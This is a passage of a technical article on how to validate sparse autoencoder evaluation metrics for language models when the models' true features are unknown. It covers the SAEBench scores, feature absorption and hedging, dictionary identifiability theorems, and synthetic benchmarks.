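# Validating sparse autoencoder metrics when a language model's true features are unknown

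## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to compare them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, use SAEs to split a model's internal state into pieces that a person can read. Since 2023 they have proposed a dozen or more designs. They choose between them using proxy metrics, which are scores that anyone can compute without knowing which pieces the model itself uses. Nobody has a list of those pieces for any language model, so a high score is at best indirect evidence that an SAE is good.

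### Activations, superposition and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google on which researchers have tested many SAEs, the vector has 2,304 entries. In most SAE work, researchers take the activation vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

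A single unit in the network, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for one thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a well-known example of one neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more features to represent than dimensions gives each feature its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, and the overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active on any one token.

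The idea of superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model represents each feature, or concept, as one direction in its activation space. If there is a direction for "this text is in French", then the further an activation vector extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. The whole vector is then roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present at that token. The hypothesis may well be false for some concepts, but the design of an SAE depends on it.

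### The autoencoder and its loss

Suppose activation vectors really are sums of a few directions out of a large unknown collection. Then one can look for the collection by searching for a set of directions in which every activation has a short description. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the standard version of the search as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

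$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $h$ is much longer than $x$, and each of its entries is one latent. A latent's encoder weights (its row of $W_E$) determine when it fires, and its decoder direction (its column of $W_D$) is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. The decoder directions form the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

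Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the second term, as Shu and colleagues note, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the number of active latents, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the sum is used instead. As a side effect, penalising the sum shrinks every positive activation towards zero.

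The loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful or match the model's features. Researchers hope that the sparsest good description is also the right one, but it clearly isn't when one concept implies another. For example, every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for "pig" and one for "mammal" has to activate both on every mention of a pig. It could use one fewer activation by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead, which would lower the loss but make the dictionary worse. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it is one reason they don't simply rank SAEs by their training loss.

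### Sparsity, reconstruction and the main designs

Two numbers summarise how well an SAE meets its training objective. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the mean activation. An SAE can nearly always improve on one measure by doing worse on the other, so researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting a curve of reconstruction quality against L0.

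Gao and colleagues point out that the curve is meaningless at the extreme. An infinitely wide SAE that fires one latent per input could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

A related score, loss recovered, looks at the model's predictions. One runs the language model three times: normally, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with the activation set to zero. If $H$ is the model's error at predicting the next token (its cross-entropy loss), the score is

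$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H^*$ belongs to the run with the reconstruction and $H_0$ to the run with zeros. A score of 1 means that the swap cost nothing. The trouble is that zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model so thoroughly that a mediocre reconstruction looks excellent beside it. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. By their own reckoning, GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

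The recurring SAE designs differ mainly in how they choose which latents fire. TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals $k$ by construction. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch, so inputs use $k$ latents on average and a complicated input can use more than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes the latent when its value falls below that threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest several dictionaries and train each smaller one to reconstruct the activation by itself, which pushes the innermost latents towards general concepts. Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder.

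### The SAEBench metrics, one by one

Most papers on new designs used to report little beyond the sparsity and reconstruction curve. To widen the comparison, Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations, and released it with more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later audited the six scores meant to measure overall quality. The example scores below are Chanin's averages for a widely used JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents. It comes from Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models.

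**Sparse probing** tests whether a few SAE latents can predict labels that people have given to texts, such as the writer's profession, the language or the topic. A probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts such a label from a model's internal activations. For each label, the procedure averages each latent over the tokens of a text and picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the label. It then trains a probe on only those latents and measures its accuracy on held-out texts. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that a single latent comes close to tracking the concept. SAEBench runs 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, with 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples each. The Gemma Scope SAE reaches an accuracy of 0.722 at $k = 1$ and 0.852 at $k = 5$, while Karvonen and colleagues got about 0.65 by probing raw entries of the residual stream.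 They also concede that different SAEs score similarly, so the test separates designs poorly.

**Sae-probes** applies the same idea on a larger scale. It uses 113 datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) originally collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to find out whether SAEs help in practical classification. SAEBench splits its five datasets into 35 tasks, so sae-probes has about three times as many. Its tasks are also more varied and often harder, such as predicting whether a headline belongs on the front page, whether an address is in Manhattan, or whether an athlete plays basketball. Sae-probes uses the latents at the last token only, while SAEBench averages them over the text, and it chooses the strength of the probe's regularisation (a penalty on large weights) by cross-validation. As in SAEBench, high accuracy with few latents is good. The Gemma Scope SAE scores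 0.763 at $k = 1$.

Sparse probing only reads latents, but the next two metrics "ablate" them, which means setting them to zero. Karvonen and colleagues argue that ablation is a stricter test than steering, where one turns a latent up to change the model's behaviour. They reason that a few influential latents may be enough to steer, whereas ablation removes a concept only if one has found all the latents that carry it.

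**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a classifier that someone has deliberately spoiled. Take short biographies of professors and nurses, and train a probe for profession on a set in which every professor is male and every nurse female. The probe picks up both signals. A second probe, trained to predict gender, identifies the $N$ latents most tied to gender, and the procedure zeroes them. It then tests the spoiled probe on a balanced set, in which men and women appear in both professions. The score is the share of the possible repair that the ablation achieved:

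$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the spoiled probe's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. If the spoiled probe's accuracy is 60%, the oracle's 95% and the repaired probe's 74%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4. A score near 1 would mean that a handful of latents held all the information about gender and none that was needed for profession. Actual scores are much lower, with the Gemma Scope SAE scoring 0.174 when ten latents are zeroed. SAEBench runs the same test on three more pairs of professions, and on four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where sentiment is the unwanted signal.

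**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** does not need a spoiled classifier. It trains one probe for each class in a set, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. To target the dentist probe, it zeroes the $N$ latents that contribute most to that probe, then measures the accuracy of all five probes again. In a well-separated dictionary, the dentist probe fails and the other four keep their accuracy. The score is the average drop in accuracy of the targeted probes minus the average drop of the others, over all choices of target. (The formula printed in SAEBench subtracts in the opposite order, which would give a good SAE a negative score. The published scores are positive, so they must be based on the drop in accuracy.) A higher score means better separation, but the scale depends heavily on $N$. The Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.025 with ten latents zeroed and 0.345 with 500.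 Karvonen and colleagues present their main SCR and TPP results at $N = 20$, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

Published descriptions of the two ablation metrics, SCR and TPP, differ slightly, though the logic of the scores is the same. In Chanin's appendix, SCR selects latents by their difference in average activation, whereas Karvonen and colleagues select them by a probe's attributions. For TPP, the appendix describes four professions and probes trained on the latents, while the original uses five professions and trains the probes on the model's activations.

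**Automated interpretation (autointerp)** needs no labelled text. It samples 1,000 latents, excluding dead ones, which never fire. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini is given passages on which it fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description of what the latent responds to. A judge, also GPT-4o-mini, then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages make the latent fire. The passages are shuffled and comprise two on which the latent fires most strongly, two more drawn in proportion to how strongly it fires, and ten picked at random. The score is the judge's accuracy, and a high score means that the description was enough to predict when the latent fires. The Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.839, but if none of the ten random passages happens to make the latent fire, a judge that always answers "none of them" is right 10 times out of 14, or 71% of the time.

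**RAVEL**, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, is the only one of the six that evaluates the text the language model generates. It uses entities with several known attributes: cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). For example, to make the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French", the procedure encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some of the latent values from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and inserts it back into the model. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to copy. The cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same.

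The disentanglement score, which people usually quote, is the average of the cause and isolation scores. Chanin defines the names differently in an appendix, where "disentangle" is the score for leaving other attributes alone and "isolation" combines the parts. However, Chanin's tables confirm that disentanglement is the average. For the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, the mean cause score is 0.676 and the mean isolation score is 0.736. These average to 0.706, exactly the mean disentanglement score in the table. The figures for a smaller SAE also agree. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that could learn its own directions, and it reached 0.87.

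Three of the eight evaluations that Karvonen and colleagues published are not among Chanin's six: loss recovered (discussed above), unlearning and absorption. The unlearning test finds latents that fire often on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia articles, forces them to negative values, and records how far the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls while its accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%. The absorption test looks for the "mammal, except pigs" problem in spelling. For each letter, it trains a probe to detect tokens beginning with that letter, finds the latents that also detect them, and looks for tokens on which those latents fall short and other latents make up the difference. The score is one minus the share that the other latents contribute.

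The absorption test has already misled its makers once, apparently because a defect in some SAEs improved their scores. In *SAEBench*, the web post that preceded the paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that plain ReLU SAEs suffered less absorption than other designs. After they improved the training recipe, the ReLU SAEs scored worst. They inspected the earlier SAEs and attributed the good scores to a large share of dead latents.

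### No comparison with the model's own features

None of these procedures compares an SAE's dictionary with the model's actual features. Sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR and TPP use probes to compute a score from human labels on text. Autointerp relies on GPT-4o-mini's judgement instead. RAVEL measures the model most directly, because it uses the model's own completions, but people chose the attributes and a supervised mask selected the latents. In the absorption test, Karvonen and colleagues use logistic regression to find what they call the "ground truth" direction for each letter.

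Suppose Gemma-2-2B has no feature for "nurse", only separate ones for hospitals, caring work and feminine pronouns. An SAE that recovered exactly those three would do worse on the nurse task at $k = 1$ than an SAE that fused them into one latent. Sparse probing would then rank the two SAEs in the wrong order, and a researcher couldn't tell from the accuracies.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised metrics can only test concepts with reliable labels, which make up a small part of what a language model encodes. They say each test therefore involves only a fraction of an SAE's latents, and some scores are noisy. They add that the metrics may not capture what a researcher learns from studying latents by hand, and that results from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M (a much smaller open model) may not hold for other models. They chose not to combine the metrics into a single score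 because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

That leaves a reader with several rankings and no way to choose between them. On the largest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of L0, but it reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK at the same sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other metrics, and absorption gives them a decent reason to think so. But their argument judges one proxy by other proxies. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage in SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if SCR had been measuring something other than quality all along. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which features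 Pythia-160M has, and as Kantamneni and colleagues also note, there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses.

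## What could count as a model's true features

To tell whether a proxy metric ranks SAEs correctly, researchers must first say what a correct SAE would contain. They use the term "true features" in at least four senses. In simple cases all four refer to the same thing, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

### Four senses of "true feature"

In artificial data, the true features are the directions that a researcher added together to make the data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) fixes 16,384 unit vectors in a 768-dimensional space, randomly draws which of them are present in each sample, gives each of those a strength, and adds them up. Researchers therefore know every direction and when it fired. A language model's activations instead come from weights trained to predict text, so anyone who speaks of the directions that generated them has already assumed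 the linear representation hypothesis.

Features can also be the concepts that people label, such as a writer's profession or the language of a text. Most SAEBench scores rely on this sense. Labels have the advantage that people can check them, but they come from outside the model. A probe that predicts "nurse" from an activation shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it.

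Many researchers would say they want to find the variables in the model's computation, meaning the quantities that one layer writes and a later layer reads. Finding these requires intervening on the model. If removing a direction from the activations changes the output as expected, the model was using something that lies along that direction.

The last sense comes from mathematics. If activations are sums of a few directions and satisfy certain further conditions, one can sometimes prove that only one dictionary describes them that sparsely, apart from the order and scale of its directions. Mathematicians call such a dictionary identifiable, and finding it takes no labels or interventions. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) separates the claim that an SAE has recovered the true concepts from the claim that independent training runs give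 the same answer. It says that the first is impossible to evaluate without access to the true concepts, and it treats the second, which is easy to measure, as a minimum requirement.

### Where the senses come apart

While looking for latents that track first letters, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two in an SAE trained on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B. One fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with a capital "L". The SAE would appear to have split one feature in two if the label is "starts with L", but to have correctly found two features if the labels also distinguish case.

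Looking at what the model uses may not identify its true features either, because what it uses could depend on the task. The later layers need only the letter's identity to complete "lion has the first letter:" with a capital L, but they presumably also need its case to copy a surname correctly.

Suppose a programmer builds the activations, so we know which directions generated them. Every token starting with L gets a direction $s$ for the letter, plus $a$ if it is lowercase or $b$ if it is a capital. The generating dictionary is $\{s, a, b\}$, with two directions active on each of these tokens. But the dictionary $\{s+a,\ s+b\}$ is smaller and reproduces the same activations with only one direction active per token. A method that rewards short descriptions will return the second dictionary, and it is hard to call that a mistake from the data alone.

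*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) discusses a similar case with colours and shapes. A network that represents three colours and three shapes has six basic features, and a small SAE might learn all six. A larger SAE can instead learn the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and so use one active latent per object rather than two. How well the combinations fit the data depends on how strongly each object's colour and shape are represented, which the labels don't specify. One direction can represent every blue square if they all contain the same amount of "blue" and of "square". If the two amounts vary independently, a single direction is not enough, and separate latents for colour and shape can reconstruct the objects more accurately.

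### Feature absorption

A sparser dictionary isn't always just as good, though one could argue that it is in both of these cases. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $p$ represents a parent concept such as "mammal" and $c$ represents whatever is specific to a child concept such as "pig". A third of the samples are zero, a third are $p$, and a third are $p+c$, so $c$ never appears without $p$. We can compare the generating dictionary $\{p, c\}$ with the dictionary $\{p, q\}$, where $q = (p+c)/\sqrt{2}$.

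| Sample | Active with $\{p, c\}$ | Active with $\{p, q\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | none | none |
| $p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| $p + c$ | $p$ and $c$ | $q$ |
| Average L0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample exactly. Since the second uses fewer active latents, it scores better on an objective that combines reconstruction with sparsity, at any positive weight on sparsity. The sum of the latents' activations, the usual substitute for L0 in training, is also lower for the second dictionary, averaging about 0.80 compared with 1 for the first. An ordinary encoder can implement this wrong solution. A latent whose encoder weights are $p - c$ fires on $p$ and stays at zero on $p+c$, which is all the second dictionary's first latent has to do.

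The wrong dictionary therefore scores better than the right one on the standard plot of reconstruction against L0. Its errors are visible only in a comparison with the known features, using GT-MCC and GT-F1 (defined in the next section). The latent for $p$ misses half of the samples that contain $p$, and $q$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $c$.

Whether the loss favors the false dictionary depends on the sparsity setting. A TopK SAE that allows one active latent per sample can't reconstruct $p+c$ with the true dictionary, so the loss favors the false one. If it allows two, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly and have the same loss.

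This is the feature absorption that the first section illustrated with "mammal, except pigs". *A is for Absorption* named the failure, and Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then let one feature (the child) fire only when another (the parent) did, without changing how often the child fired. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent included the parent's direction. The SAE still recovered the two features outside this hierarchy.

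The researchers also traced an instance of this in Gemma-2-2B, where they could check what the model itself was using. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Once the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

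So the model was using an "S" direction on a token where the SAE's "S" latent did not activate. This is a stronger case than the split between "l" and "L" because here the labelled concept matches the model's own variable, and the SAE's latent fails to track either. The example is one token in one SAE, but the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

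*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a loss that runs the other way, in which one latent for a family (fruit) replaces separate latents for its members (apple, banana, pear). Suppose $k$ members are active, and each differs from the family direction by a residual of size $\alpha$. Keeping them separate takes $k$ active latents. Using the family direction alone takes one latent but leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the single latent is cheaper once $\lambda$ exceeds

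$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two active members the boundary is $2\alpha^2$, and with many it approaches $\alpha^2$. So there is a sparsity setting below which the members remain. The example with $p$ and $c$ has no such setting, because the false dictionary adds no reconstruction error.

### Feature hedging

Absorption happens when an SAE has enough latents for both features. If it has too few, minimizing reconstruction error alone can make it learn a direction that matches neither feature. Suppose an SAE has a single latent and no bias term, and the data has the same three kinds of sample. If the latent points along $p$, it reconstructs $p$ exactly but misses $c$ entirely, and the average squared error is 1/3. The best direction is proportional to $p + 0.62c$, which reconstructs neither $p$ nor $p+c$ exactly but reduces the average error to about 0.13. The latent fires on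 the same samples in both cases, so a sparsity penalty that counts active latents can't correct the direction.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this failure and studied when it occurs, using single-latent SAEs on two features. When the child fired in a fifth of the samples that contained the parent, the latent picked up a component of the child about a quarter as large as the parent's. Positive correlation without a hierarchy had the same effect, but a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent it, because mixing in a feature that sometimes appears alone makes the latent fire more often. When one feature made the other less likely, the latent acquired a negative component of the other, and no sparsity penalty helped. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it correctly learned correlated features that did not form a hierarchy.

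Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their narrow inner dictionaries are more prone to hedging.

To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original. If the old latents had included parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, this shift exceeded the shift along 64 random directions at every width from 128 to 65,536, and it was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. Random directions are a rather lenient baseline, though, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so ordinary drift during training might also align better with trained latents than with random directions. The steep decline in the shift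 as width increases is harder to explain this way, and the toy models predict it.

### What a unique answer requires

Dictionary learning is older than SAEs, and its theorems give fairly precise conditions under which the sparsest description is the right one. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves such a result for noiseless data and a dictionary with exactly as many directions as dimensions. Each feature must be present with a small probability, independently of the others, and its strength must be equally likely to be positive or negative. Given on the order of $n \log n$ samples in $n$ dimensions, any dictionary that describes the data as sparsely as the true one is almost certainly the true one, up to the order and scale of its directions.

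The idea behind the proof also explains absorption. Two rare, independent features mostly appear in different samples, so a mixture of them is active more often than either alone, and searching for sparse activity recovers the original features. This argument fails when one feature, $c$, occurs only with another, $p$, because a mixture can then be sparser than $p$. Across samples with neither feature, only $p$, and both, the strengths are 0, 1, 1 for $p$ and 0, 0, 1 for $c$. The difference $p - c$ is 0, 1, 0, which is active less often than $p$.

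Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, had earlier proved something weaker under similar assumptions: if the directions overlap little enough, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the sparsity cost. A search that starts near it will find it, but one that starts elsewhere might settle on another dictionary. (In their experiments with two dimensions, it was typically the only minimum.)

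In their random models, both of these results require a dictionary no larger than the number of dimensions, whereas superposition assumes a larger one. For larger dictionaries, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which any sparsity-constrained method that reconstructs the data must have found the original dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) describes two requirements that such results share. The features must occur in sufficiently diverse combinations, and the dictionary must have the right structure. One common structural condition is that no $2k$ of its directions are linearly dependent, where $k$ is the number active at once. If four directions satisfied $u + v = w + x$, for example, then $u$ and $v$ together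 would produce the same activation as $w$ and $x$, and nobody could tell which pair was present. Nelson and colleagues prove a related impossibility result, that for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well but fire different latents. In such a case, knowing the right dictionary would not be enough to determine which features are active.

Recent theorems about SAEs relax some of these premises and keep others. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers an unknown number of features, but it identifies the smallest set that explains the data, which in the letter L example would be the pair $s+a$ and $s+b$. It also requires that features overlap little and that only a limited number are present in each sample. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the SAE's optimal solution recovers every feature as sparsity becomes extreme, meaning that almost no sample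 contains more than one feature. The recovery is unique if the SAE has as many latents as there are features. SAEs on language models typically use tens of latents per token, so the theorem describes a rather different situation.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) contains the most ambitious of these results. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a large dictionary, in which no small set of directions is close to linearly dependent. It also assumes richness, meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together somewhere, at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with a lower maximum number of active features. A dictionary with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ of them for some activations.

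The feature $c$ violates the richness condition, since no sample contains $c$ without $p$. It also violates the condition that Nelson and colleagues use, which requires that, for any feature, two samples can share that feature and no other. Two samples that share "pig" always share "mammal" as well. Nelson and colleagues apply their condition to an SAE's learned latents because they can't observe the true features. The false dictionary $\{p, q\}$ satisfies the condition because its two latents never fire together, although the true dictionary does not, so an SAE could learn the same wrong features on every run.

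Peng and colleagues do treat hierarchies in a separate theorem, and they start from the fact that the directions are no longer unique. If $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the strengths of the two features, then for any number $\mu$

$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + \mu z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \mu p)$$

For positive $\mu$ this is harmless, because the rewritten latents fire on the same samples as before. Absorption is the case $\mu = -1$, where the parent's latent drops to zero whenever the strengths are equal. Peng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. The parent's latent would then have to go negative on some samples, which SAEs don't allow. With this and further assumptions about the data, they prove that, for the more common families, a large enough SAE recovers which samples the parent and its children fire on. So whether absorption is optimal depends partly on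 how strongly models represent "pig" compared with "mammal", and existing definitions of a feature don't seem to include this relative strength.

Language models are not known to meet these conditions, and some of the conditions look false for them, so the theorems don't establish that sparsity is a reliable guide in language models. Concepts often imply one another, and text doesn't contain every combination of them. Reconstructions are far from exact even with 16 million latents. Some features may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose how many features their synthetic model has, how strongly these correlate, and how much hierarchy there is, and they acknowledge that they don't know these values for a real model.

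### Whether there is a correct dictionary to find

Leask and colleagues test whether a large enough SAE will find "canonical units", meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents duplicate what the smaller SAE already has and make its reconstruction worse. Others improve it, so they must carry information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", while the 768-latent version has no similar latent.

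For their second method, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, to see whether large SAEs learn compounds. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of SAE gives a unique and complete set of basic features.

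This is good evidence against treating any particular SAE's latents as the model's true features, but weaker evidence against the existence of true features. There is no reason to expect 768 latents to hold everything GPT-2 represents. Absorption would also produce compound latents in a model that did have basic features, since $q$ is a compound of $p$ and $c$. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining 45% could be specific to Einstein, in which case "Einstein" is a feature in its own right, related to the others without being their sum. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

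Peng and colleagues argue that basic features exist, or at least that the hypothesis makes correct predictions. If there are basic features, their theory implies that SAEs learn the most common ones first and that larger SAEs add rarer ones. Features from a small SAE should then persist in every larger one. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity constraint, the overlap was at most 15% and usually almost zero.

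This much overlap would be surprising if SAE latents were arbitrary, so it shows that something in the data constrains the SAE, but not that the constraint leads the SAE to the model's own variables. The researchers counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and the false direction $q$ has a similarity of 0.707 with both $p$ and $c$, so it would count as a match for either. Two SAEs that had absorbed the same feature in the same way would match perfectly.

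Their third test addresses hierarchies more directly. For word prefixes, places and biological species, they checked whether some latent fired in agreement with each label, from the most general to the most specific. At every level, agreement was best in the two largest SAEs. In one case, the prefix "a", the general latent's agreement fell as the SAE grew and then recovered, as the theory predicts. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so too tight a limit on active latents may have caused it. That agrees with the example of $p$ and $c$, where allowing a second active latent removes the pressure to absorb. But the third test again relies on human labels, and neither model generates text. The results make it more plausible than it was in 2025 that hidden basic features exist, but they don't identify those features in Gemma-2-2B.

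The other response to Leask and colleagues is to stop looking for a single answer. They advise researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. On this view, whether "L" is one feature or two depends on the task, since detecting the letter needs only one latent but studying capitalisation needs two. Chanin and colleagues say much the same about the pair of L latents in *A is for Absorption*.

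The idea that the right level of detail depends on the task can excuse too much. It is hard to think of a task that calls for a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on the word "short". Anyone who used it to detect the letter would get a wrong answer for that word, and anyone who used it to explain the model's spelling would miss where the information is represented. So a dictionary could misdescribe the model at every level of detail, even if the right level depends on the task.

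The two positions also imply different standards for a proxy metric. If "true" depends on the purpose, a metric is good when it predicts success at a stated task, which a researcher can check by doing the task. The same metric might then work for detection but not for steering. If a model has definite features that nobody has found, a good metric has to track something researchers can't observe directly. A metric could then rank SAEs in the wrong order for years, even if every other proxy gave the same ranking.

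## How a metric is checked against known features

Researchers can check a metric on artificial activations because, unlike in a language model, the true features are known. They choose a set of features, generate activations from them, train a varied collection of SAEs (the panel), and measure how well each SAE recovered the features. They then rank the same SAEs by the proxy metric and compare this with their ranking by feature recovery. The metric passes if the two rankings roughly agree.

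The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ SAEs without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j \Delta_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference between SAE $j$'s places in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means that one ranking says nothing about the other.

This kind of check is older than the current benchmarks. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) wanted to know how many features are active at once in a language model, and first tested four measures on synthetic data in which they had set that number themselves. Counting the non-zero coefficients gave too high a figure. They couldn't compare the final training loss with a count because it depended on the scale of the activations. The other two measures worked better. One was the sum of the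 coefficients divided by the average largest coefficient, and the other was a "normalised loss" that rescales the training loss in a similar way. Both came close to the true number for readings below about 20 and levelled off above that. They also separated sparse data from three datasets that weren't sparse sums of features.

Deng and colleagues then applied the normalised loss to the token embeddings of small language models. The values fell in the range where the measure had been accurate, so the researchers took them as good approximations to the true sparsity, assuming that the embeddings are sparse sums. Later checks follow the same method and depend on the same assumption.

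### Generating the activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench-16k, a standard synthetic model, so that researchers could compare SAEs on identical data. Its $N = 16{,}384$ feature directions $d_i$ start as random unit vectors in $D = 768$ dimensions, and 100 steps of gradient descent then push them slightly apart. They can't all be perpendicular because there are more features than dimensions, and on average a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have about the same average.

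Each feature has a firing rate $p_i$ that falls with its position in the list, in proportion to $i^{-1/2}$. The rates run from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. To decide which features fire in a given sample, the program draws one correlated random score per feature and compares it with a threshold:

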